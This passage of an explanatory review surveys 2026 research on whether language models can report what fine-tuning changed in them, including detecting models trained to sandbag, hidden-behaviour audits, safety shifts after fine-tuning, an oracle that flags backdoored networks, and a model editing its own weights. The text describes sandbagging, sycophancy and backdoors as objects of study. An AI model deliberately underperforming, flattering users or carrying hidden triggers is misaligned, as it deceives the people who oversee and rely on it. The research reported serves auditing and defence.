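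One test involved sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to sandbag, and ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter whose training included sandbagging, these models described themselves as sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The descriptions also got the details wrong. They typically gave a subject and a password, as in the adapter's training examples, rather than the circumstances in which these models actually underperform.

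The choice of training models also affects the answers. Adding the harmless roles to the training set cut correct reports on some of the harmful AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. In another experiment, they included yes-or-no questions in the training, and the adapter then judged with over 90% accuracy whether a model had a given behaviour. It seems easier for the adapter to confirm a suggested behaviour than to identify one unprompted.

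An independent test in July 2026 found the adapter hard to rely on. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) applied a released adapter to seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours and one without. They asked 100 general questions, sampled five replies to each, and counted a hit if at least one reply described the behaviour. The hit rate was 1.00 for a model that slips French phrases into its English and 0.00 for a model that switches to French entirely. Across all eight models, 59% of replies described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have.

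The hit rate was also 1.00 for a model that formats its replies as a computer terminal. The default settings of the published training script would have put both that behaviour and the French phrases in the adapter's training set, but Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm that the released adapter used those settings. If it did, its two perfect scores don't measure how well it describes new behaviours. Changing only the technical settings of the fine-tuning that taught the model to add French phrases cut the hit rate from nearly perfect to almost zero.

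Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model under audit. They compare the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts, and train the adapter to keep the difference active while the model describes itself. The average hit rate rose from 0.39 to 0.66, and false descriptions fell to 29% of replies. Based on labels from six independent raters, the reduction in false descriptions was smaller, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 rather than 2.

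This method requires the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could read instead. But the reports seem to reflect more than the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points in its training and trained an adapter for each. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had hardly learned the behaviour and jumped above 0.50 once it had, although the data were the same throughout.

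### How much does the adapter contribute?

Even a very small adapter can help a model describe what fine-tuning taught it. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Adding a single vector to the activations at layer 20 made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. We would expect an adapter to need more capacity than this if it taught the model to examine its weights. *Introspection Adapters* concludes that the information is already available in the model's activations and only needs drawing out.

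In one example, the researchers took a model trained to add safety warnings to every sentence and translated its activations at each layer into words. Even without an adapter, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers when the model described itself, but they faded before the last layers and didn't reach the reply. With a one-layer adapter, they lasted through the final layers. Adapters placed after the middle of the network worked less well, perhaps because too few layers remained. This fits the suggestion by Atkinson and colleagues that learned preferences must be available early enough for later layers to put them into words.

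Experiments in August 2026 with the released Llama adapter and models raise the possibility that the adapter mainly puts the model into a different role. The experimenters replaced the adapter with a vector that makes the model act like a particular character. They derived each vector from ordinary role-play, with no information about the hidden behaviours. They expected the "spy" vector to suppress confessions, but the models described their trained behaviours about as often as with the adapter, and sometimes more often. A "comedian" vector did similarly well.

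False reports were easy to induce in the same experiments. When the experimenters started the reply with a misleading opening, the adapter gave far fewer correct reports. Even a neutral opening led the original model, which has no hidden behaviour, to claim one nearly every time. It did so without the adapter too, so this weakness comes from the underlying model.

The role vectors undermine the idea that the adapter has learned a special procedure for reading updates. They don't show that the adapter's reports are baseless, because a spy-like model can describe its trained behaviour only if it contains information about that behaviour. The comparison also covers only a selection of models with fairly conspicuous quirks, and none from AuditBench. A vector that makes a model talk more freely about itself may also produce more false claims, and the adapter seems to have been more precise.

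### Side effects nobody planned

In all these studies, researchers chose a behaviour and then trained the model to show it. Fine-tuning in practice often changes a model in ways its developers didn't intend. For example, a company might train a model on customer service conversations and find that it now refuses fewer harmful requests.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They gave each of them, and the two originals, 1,523 prompts from safety tests. They then compared how readily each fine-tuned model and its original complied, and used the difference to set the correct answers to questions about a given type of harm, such as "What is your current safety level shift". The five possible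 answers ranged from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier".

They also redesigned the adapter. In the usual design, the shared adapter sees only the layer's input $x$, and its output is added to that of the fine-tuning update, $\Delta h = \Delta W_i\,x$. Their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) takes the output of the original weights and the output of the update as separate inputs:

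$$h = W_0x + B\begin{bmatrix}A_1\,\mathrm{norm}(W_0x)\\ A_2\,\mathrm{norm}(\Delta h)\end{bmatrix}$$

The matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ each compress one input to a short vector, and $B$ turns both vectors into a change to the layer's output. The adapter can therefore process what fine-tuning changed at each layer, instead of inferring it from activations that mix it with everything else. It still receives only the update's effect on the current text, not the update itself.

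The table shows averages, over both base models, of accuracy and a related measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight. The probe reads the fine-tuned model's activations.

| Test | Most common answer | Probe | Ordinary adapter | DAIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New models, familiar types of harm | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new types of harm | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
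| New models, new types of harm | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The new design helps most in the hardest test, where the ordinary adapter barely beats always giving the most common answer, but the gain differs between models. DAIA correctly identified the direction of the change (safer, riskier or neither) 56.3% of the time with Qwen, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common answer. With Gemma, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%.

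Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that, given the probe's results, there is no clear practical reason to use an adapter just to get a label. An adapter can also write a report of what changed, and DAIA's reports were better than the ordinary adapter's. But the questions that prompt these reports name the type of harm, so the model doesn't have to discover what to report on.

### Reading a fact without a cue

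Unlike the experiments described so far, *Imprint Reader* (September 2026) tests whether a model can state an arbitrary fact it has just learned, with no hint of the subject. That makes it the closest test of looking up stored facts in this way.

The Reader is a copy of Qwen3-14B, and training adjusts all of its weights instead of a small adapter. To make a training example for a fact, the researchers write eight versions of a question and its answer, fine-tune a temporary copy of the original model on them for 64 steps, and keep only the weight update $\Delta\theta_k$. They do the same for behaviours, using eight demonstrations of each. The facts come from benchmark questions and their solutions, and include equations and definitions as well as names and dates.

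A training step then works as follows:

1. A program mounts the update on the Reader by adding it to the Reader's weights, $\theta_R + \Delta\theta_k$. This is possible because both started from the same model, so each number in the update has a matching weight.
2. It asks a question that contains no clue to the content, such as a request to summarise the knowledge change the model has just undergone. There are 224 such questions, and the program chooses among them at random.
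3. It computes the loss for the correct statement $k$, given the question $m$: $-\log p(k \mid m,\ \theta_R + \Delta\theta_k)$.
4. It removes the update and adjusts the Reader's own weights to reduce the loss.

A quarter of the examples are controls. Half of these mount an update of all zeros, and half mount random noise. In both cases, the correct answer is that there is nothing to report. The controls are meant to prevent the kind of false reports that the introspection adapters produce.

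The researchers also kept a fact only if the model couldn't answer the question before the update and could answer it afterwards. So if the Reader fails, it can't be because the model never learned the fact.

They tested the Reader on 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours, with 100 attempts at each. At least one attempt was right for 16% of the behaviours but only 2% of the facts (pass@100). To count as right, a description of a fact had to include the subject, the relation, the value and any necessary qualification, so a correct name without its context scored nothing.

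A second test shows that the Reader does get some information from the update. The researchers measured the probability of the correct statement with the matching update mounted and with an update for another item of the same type. The matching update lowered the loss by an average of 0.1255 per token across facts and behaviours. This makes a correct statement of 20 tokens about 12 times as likely ($e^{20 \times 0.1255} \approx 12.3$), which is a small gain when the Reader has to find that statement among all the facts it could name.

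The Reader's weights may be more useful for changing models than for describing them. The researchers described a desired habit, such as choosing software tools carefully, and calculated which changes to the Reader would make that description more likely. Applying part of those changes to the original Qwen3-14B raised its score on a test of tool use from 41.69% to 44.60%. Putting the description in the prompt instead raised the score to 42.75%.

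### Why headlines are easier than facts

The 2% result is far below the near-perfect scores for hidden topics and headlines, partly because the scoring was strict and the range of possible answers was wider. The rest of the explanation here is an interpretation that none of these studies tests directly.

The headline models learned to write about their event whenever someone asked for a short news story, even though the request doesn't mention the event, so a general question can also bring it up. A behaviour such as adding safety warnings is similar because it affects replies on many subjects. But a fact learned as the answer to a specific question may have no effect until its subject comes up. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, which starts from the name in the prompt. If a question names nobody, the update may add little to the activations that would identify the fact.

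Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) found support for this with longer texts. In *From LoRA to Language*, they tried to recover instruction documents from adapters that had replaced them. They attached each adapter to its original model and trained a second, shared adapter to make the combination write out the document. When the first adapter had been trained to reproduce the document's text, this method recovered 39 to 44% of the key instructions in new documents, compared with 1.3 to 1.5% when the wrong adapter was attached. It recovered only 1 to 2% when the first adapter had been trained only on answers that followed the instructions.

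The facts in *Imprint Reader* fall between these cases. The model learned to produce the answer, but only when asked about the right subject. If that is the obstacle, naming the subject in the Reader's question should raise its score sharply. But the experiment was designed to exclude the subject's name as a cue, and with it the Reader could succeed by ordinary recall.

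## Reading raw weights

Some systems take weights as input, unlike *Imprint Reader*, where no part of the network receives the weight update as input. The idea of reading weights this way is more than thirty years old, and in late 2026 several groups tried it with general-purpose language models.

### A network that can address its own weights

In 1993, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an "introspective" neural network that could read and change every one of its own weights. It is a recurrent network, which works in time steps and carries its activations from one step to the next. Besides the inputs and outputs for its task, it has some special ones:

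- *Evaluation inputs* show the network how well it is doing.
- *Analysing outputs* spell out the address of a weight as a binary number.
- A *value input* receives the current value of that weight at the next step.
- *Modifying outputs* spell out the address of a weight to change, and one more output sets the size of the change.

Let $w_j$ be the weight with address $a_j$, $r$ the address on the analysing outputs, $m$ the address on the modifying outputs and $\delta$ the size of the change. At step $t$, the network reads and writes as follows:

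$$\text{value}(t+1) = \sum_j g\big(\lVert r(t)-a_j\rVert^2\big)\,w_j(t), \qquad w_j(t+1) = w_j(t) + \delta(t)\,g\big(\lVert m(t)-a_j\rVert^2\big)$$

The function $g$ is close to 1 when two addresses match and close to 0 when they don't. It falls off smoothly, so ordinary training can teach the network which addresses to write.

A standard language model can't read its own weights, but this ability would be a poor way to look up facts. Each step returns one number, which carries almost no information about, for example, Marie Curie. A network with 27 billion weights would need 35-bit addresses and 27 billion steps to read itself once, and the design has no way to turn the numbers into words.

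Hardly anyone tested such networks in practice until 2022, when Irie, Schlag and colleagues, Schmidhuber among them, revived the idea as a self-referential weight matrix. Their matrix $W$ takes an input and produces an ordinary output, two vectors $k$ and $q$, and a number $\beta$. The network then sends $k$ and $q$ back through the same matrix and uses the results to change it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \sigma(\beta)\,\big(W\varphi(q) - W\varphi(k)\big)\,\varphi(k)^\top$$

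Here $\varphi$ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to one, and $\sigma(\beta)$ sets the size of the step. The update moves the matrix's response to $k$ towards its response to $q$. Irie and colleagues tested the design on recognising new kinds of image from a few examples and on simple video games, where it was competitive with comparable networks.

The new version reads its weights by passing a vector through them and taking the output. It has no addresses, so this is closer to recall than to inspecting entries. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* describes the wider family of fast weight programmers, in which one network changes the weights of another as input arrives, giving it a short-term memory. In the self-referential version, a single network changes its own weights.

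### Weights as tokens

A language model could describe a network in words if it could read the network's weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, October 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to read the weights of other networks. Each target network is a tiny transformer that sorts four-token sequences into ten classes and has about 2,000 weights, not counting its token vectors.

A program cuts each weight matrix of the target into rows of 8 or 16 numbers. A learned layer converts every row into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the length Qwen uses for its own tokens, and adds a label for the matrix the row came from. Qwen then processes the rows much as it processes words. Each training step uses a different target, so Qwen can't succeed by memorising one.

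The weight reader first had to learn to multiply a weight matrix by a vector, the basic operation in any network. Its accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without labels to distinguish the weights from the vector, it never learned the task.

Kabra and colleagues next asked Qwen to compute the target's whole feed-forward part in a single pass. Accuracy stalled at 45%, and Qwen had reached that level by learning to copy the layer's input $h$ and ignore the weights. A classifier that sees only $h$ scores 45.1%, because a layer adds its result to $h$.

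Qwen did much better when it had to do only one multiplication at a time. In the final version, it makes five passes for each run of the target, one per multiplication. Ordinary code does everything in between, including chaining the steps together, which was the remaining difficulty. This system predicted the outputs of new targets with 99.0% accuracy. Any ordinary program can also do the multiplications exactly, so the result shows only that a language model can learn to work with raw weights at all. Kabra and colleagues say that showing this was their aim.

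### Finding hidden triggers

An auditor may only need to notice that something about a network's weights is unusual, without reproducing every output. Kabra and colleagues therefore trained a second reader, the oracle, to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons or a dominant pathway through its attention. They trained it on networks in which they had deliberately planted harmless defects.

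They then tested the oracle on backdoored networks, which behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. The oracle's training data had included no such networks. They used its answers to 13 of the questions to compute a suspicion score for each network.

The AUROC, introduced earlier for a model's confidence in its answers, here measures how well the scores separate networks with a backdoor from clean ones. With 50 networks of each kind, there are 2,500 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, and an AUROC of 0.93 means that the backdoored network scores higher in about 2,325 of them. The oracle averaged 0.93 over five runs on the standard kind of trigger, and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. The table compares the oracle on that mixture with the best simple formula that Kabra and colleagues wrote by hand.

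| Kind of trigger | Formula | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Designed to evade such formulas | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Much fainter | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Uses a different part of the network | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The formula does at least as well as the oracle on the triggers it was written for, but it is useless on two of the others. The oracle is never excellent but is somewhat useful on all of them, which is an advantage for an auditor who doesn't know which trigger to expect. However, the setting that catches 94% of standard backdoors also flags 20% of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had a backdoor, about 9 of the alarms would be right and 198 would be wrong.

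Surprisingly, starting from the reader that had learned to simulate networks lowered the oracle's overall AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. The questions are about general properties, such as how large certain weights are, and can be answered without working out what the network computes. The oracle can therefore detect that a network looks abnormal without identifying the trigger or its effect.

Scale is the main obstacle to applying this to language models. As an illustration, suppose that a model with 27 billion weights consisted entirely of rows of 5,120 numbers. It would need

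$$\frac{27{,}000{,}000{,}000}{5{,}120} \approx 5.3\text{ million}$$

row-tokens, compared with a few hundred for the tiny targets. Each token would also have to carry much more. In the experiment, 8 or 16 numbers expand into 2,048, so nothing has to be lost, whereas here 5,120 numbers would have to fit into the same space. Kabra and colleagues suggest compressing the weights first but haven't tested whether the signs of a backdoor would survive.

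### Weight-space programming

Kabra and colleagues trained a model specifically to read weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (blog post, 2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues instead gave weights to an ordinary model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, the prompt contained the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as plain text. Without tools, Astra answered that the game was Breakout and gave its confidence as 99%. It named the right game for all four networks they tested.

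The prompt made this easier than it sounds by labelling the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each input corresponded to a square of the playing field. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, drew a heat map of the first layer's weights with a few lines of code and found that a person could recognise most of the games from it. In Breakout, for example, the agent's weights lie in a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Estimating such a map without a calculator is still impressive, but Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a similar result from a much smaller model.

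Astra also named the shapes drawn by three small image generators. In four attempts, it couldn't tell which of two small language models flattered its users, even using Python to analyse the weights. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it got all three pairs right. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

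In the most widely reported experiment, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make another small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at maths without training it. Astra raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that this experiment has little in common with reading numbers in a prompt. Astra worked in Python and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text. It read raw weights without tools in only three of the experiments, all on networks with at most 172,000 weights.

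### What Astra changed in Qwen

Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to get stuck repeating the same lines. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the repair from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one productive and one repetitive in each pair, and ran Qwen on them.
2. It subtracted the average activations on the productive texts from those on the repetitive ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a "loop direction" $u$.
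3. In two of the layers, it looked at the matrix that produces the output of the feed-forward part. Each column $w_j$ of this matrix is a vector that the layer can add to the activations, and $u^\top w_j$ is how far the column pushes them towards looping.
4. It picked the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest on looping text, and reversed them:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - 6\,(u^\top w_j)\,u$$

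A column that pushed by 1 towards looping now pushes by 5 away from it. The share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33%. In an earlier test on training problems, removing the loop direction from every column raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it only to 12.5%.

Astra's diagnosis is sound, but Astra made it by running the model and comparing activations, and turned to the weights only once it knew which direction to look for. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes activations in a chosen direction. Barry used a standard optimisation method to choose the columns and got the same benefit while changing an eighth as many weights.

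The edit also reduced looping rather than adding knowledge of maths. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, according to Maier. He notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each budget, and that Qwen reached only 14.1% with 25 batches instead of 50.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude raised Qwen's score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% with a different edit, which made Qwen's choice of tokens more random and adjusted the probabilities of "Wait" and of the token that ends its thinking. The added randomness alone accounts for about a third of the gain. So two quite different edits fixed the same fault, and neither required a detailed account of what Qwen's weights contain.

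### Reading or guessing?

A language model has seen many descriptions of public datasets and benchmarks, so it may recognise a network from its outline, such as the number of inputs and outputs, and fill in the rest from memory. The activation readers that answered from their own knowledge had the same problem.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, November 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could work out, without tools, what images a classifier had learned from by reading its roughly 125,000 weights. Claude did get some real information from the weights. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. Certain running averages in that kind of network start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, so values near $0.9^3 = 0.729$ indicate three updates.

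It also named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photos in ten classes, with 90% confidence. In the usual order of the classes, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals, and the weights of the last layer fall into those two groups. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change what the network has learned. Claude found the new grouping but said it matched the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. It described the outputs for automobile and truck as deer and horse.

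So Claude had read from the weights which outputs belong together, and supplied their names from memory. It did the same with less familiar data, mistaking a network trained on Japanese characters for one trained on handwritten digits. It also said, with 70% confidence, that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy was a classifier of animal photos, and it labelled the output for trees "frog".

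Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and he tested a different model from Takehi and colleagues. His tests also show that Claude didn't rely on shape alone, because it distinguished the characters from CIFAR-10 although both networks had the same shape. All his images were the same size, so his evidence for guessing by shape is indirect.

Kundu's replication is a more direct test. He trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded them with unused inputs and outputs so that they all had the same shape. That shape happened to match LunarLander, one of the four tasks, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu changed the padding, 21 of 28 answers named another benchmark that has the new shape. Claude got the other seven right, and it noticed that some inputs were unused in those seven attempts and no others. In one, it counted six inputs in use and concluded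 that the task was Acrobot.

Even with tools, language models still read structure from raw weights better than content. Kundu gave Claude a Python environment and the middle layers of small language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese or English. Claude found the attention head that copies repeated text in all 15 sessions, but it also named English as the training data in all 15, whichever of the three the model had been trained on.

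In one contrary result, Claude picked out the flattering language model from its weights in six out of six attempts, a task Astra had failed. Claude had the vectors for the model's vocabulary, which connect the weights to words. This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can learn something about a language model's behaviour from weights alone, but the question named the trait and left only two possible answers.

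Network size also limits what a model can read without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites research by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Kundu's most compact format uses about 2.6 tokens per weight, so a printout of a 27-billion-parameter model would be about 70 billion tokens long.

### A model that edits its own weights

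In all these cases, one model reads another. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its own. At the start of a session, it receives a summary of how it did on a set of maths problems. It can then take three kinds of action:

- write Python code that reads and changes a copy of its weights
- have the original and edited versions answer the same practice problems
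- obtain the activations that a text produces.

A session allows 20 runs of the model and 200 runs of code. The software blocks ordinary training. It also blocks edits to the last steps of the network and edits that only rescale a whole matrix, so the model can't simply make its output more random, which Claude had done.

In one session, the model learned that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, much as Astra had done with Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its first edits, in late layers, made things worse. It then slightly weakened the difference between the two sets of activations in layer 8, and its accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

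The largest gain came from another session, which added a check of each edit on reserved problems. The model raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers each, rose by 6.6 points, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. In the first eight such sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted one three times. Two of the three submitted edits were significantly better than the original. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 9-billion-parameter version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

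A second experiment relied more on the weights. In a copy of the model, Fan, He and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. Its first guess was the earliest layers. It then measured the largest weight in each of the layers' output matrices and found one in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix. No other output matrix had a weight above about 162 times its typical size.

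The model capped extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 others, which raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping only that matrix would have raised it to 55.0%. So the model had found the fault, but most of its other changes made the copy worse.

Neither experiment gives evidence of privileged access. The model examined its weights by writing code and reading the printed results, which any other model could do with the same files. Its tasks were to stop losing answers and to repair a copy. It succeeded at both without having to say what facts it held, so its success doesn't show that it could.

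### Using weights, finding faults and stating facts

People use "reading weights" for three largely separate abilities. The first is computing with weights. Kabra and colleagues' reader can multiply by a matrix, which doesn't require knowing what the matrix is for. The second is writing weights for a known computation. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra wrote a Breakout player of 20,486 weights in a single reply. It scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same design after 500 million steps of training. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had a coding agent add attention heads and neurons to a small Qwen model, which could then multiply 20-digit numbers. In both cases, the meaning of the weights was known from their design, but trained weights come with no such design.

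Diagnosing a fault requires comparing it with something normal, such as a typical weight or the activations on a successful answer. The damaged matrix in layer 30 stood out by its size alone, so the model could find it without knowing any of the facts the matrix helps to recall.

A look-up would need to state what the weights contain, and none of these experiments did that for a fact in a language model. Meng and colleagues' key-value account of storage suggests why this is harder. A reader that has only the matrix lacks the key, which is the vector for Marie Curie. The obvious way to get the key is to run her name through the layers below. The reader would also need the layers above to get from the value to "Warsaw", and using all these layers amounts to ordinary recall, only slower.

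A model with Fan, He and colleagues' tools could do this for every name on a long list, which would be another way to build a list like GPTKB's. If someone deleted Curie's birthplace from the model's weights and gave it both versions, it could find which matrix had changed with a few lines of code. To learn that the change concerned Curie, it would still have to come up with her name and query it.
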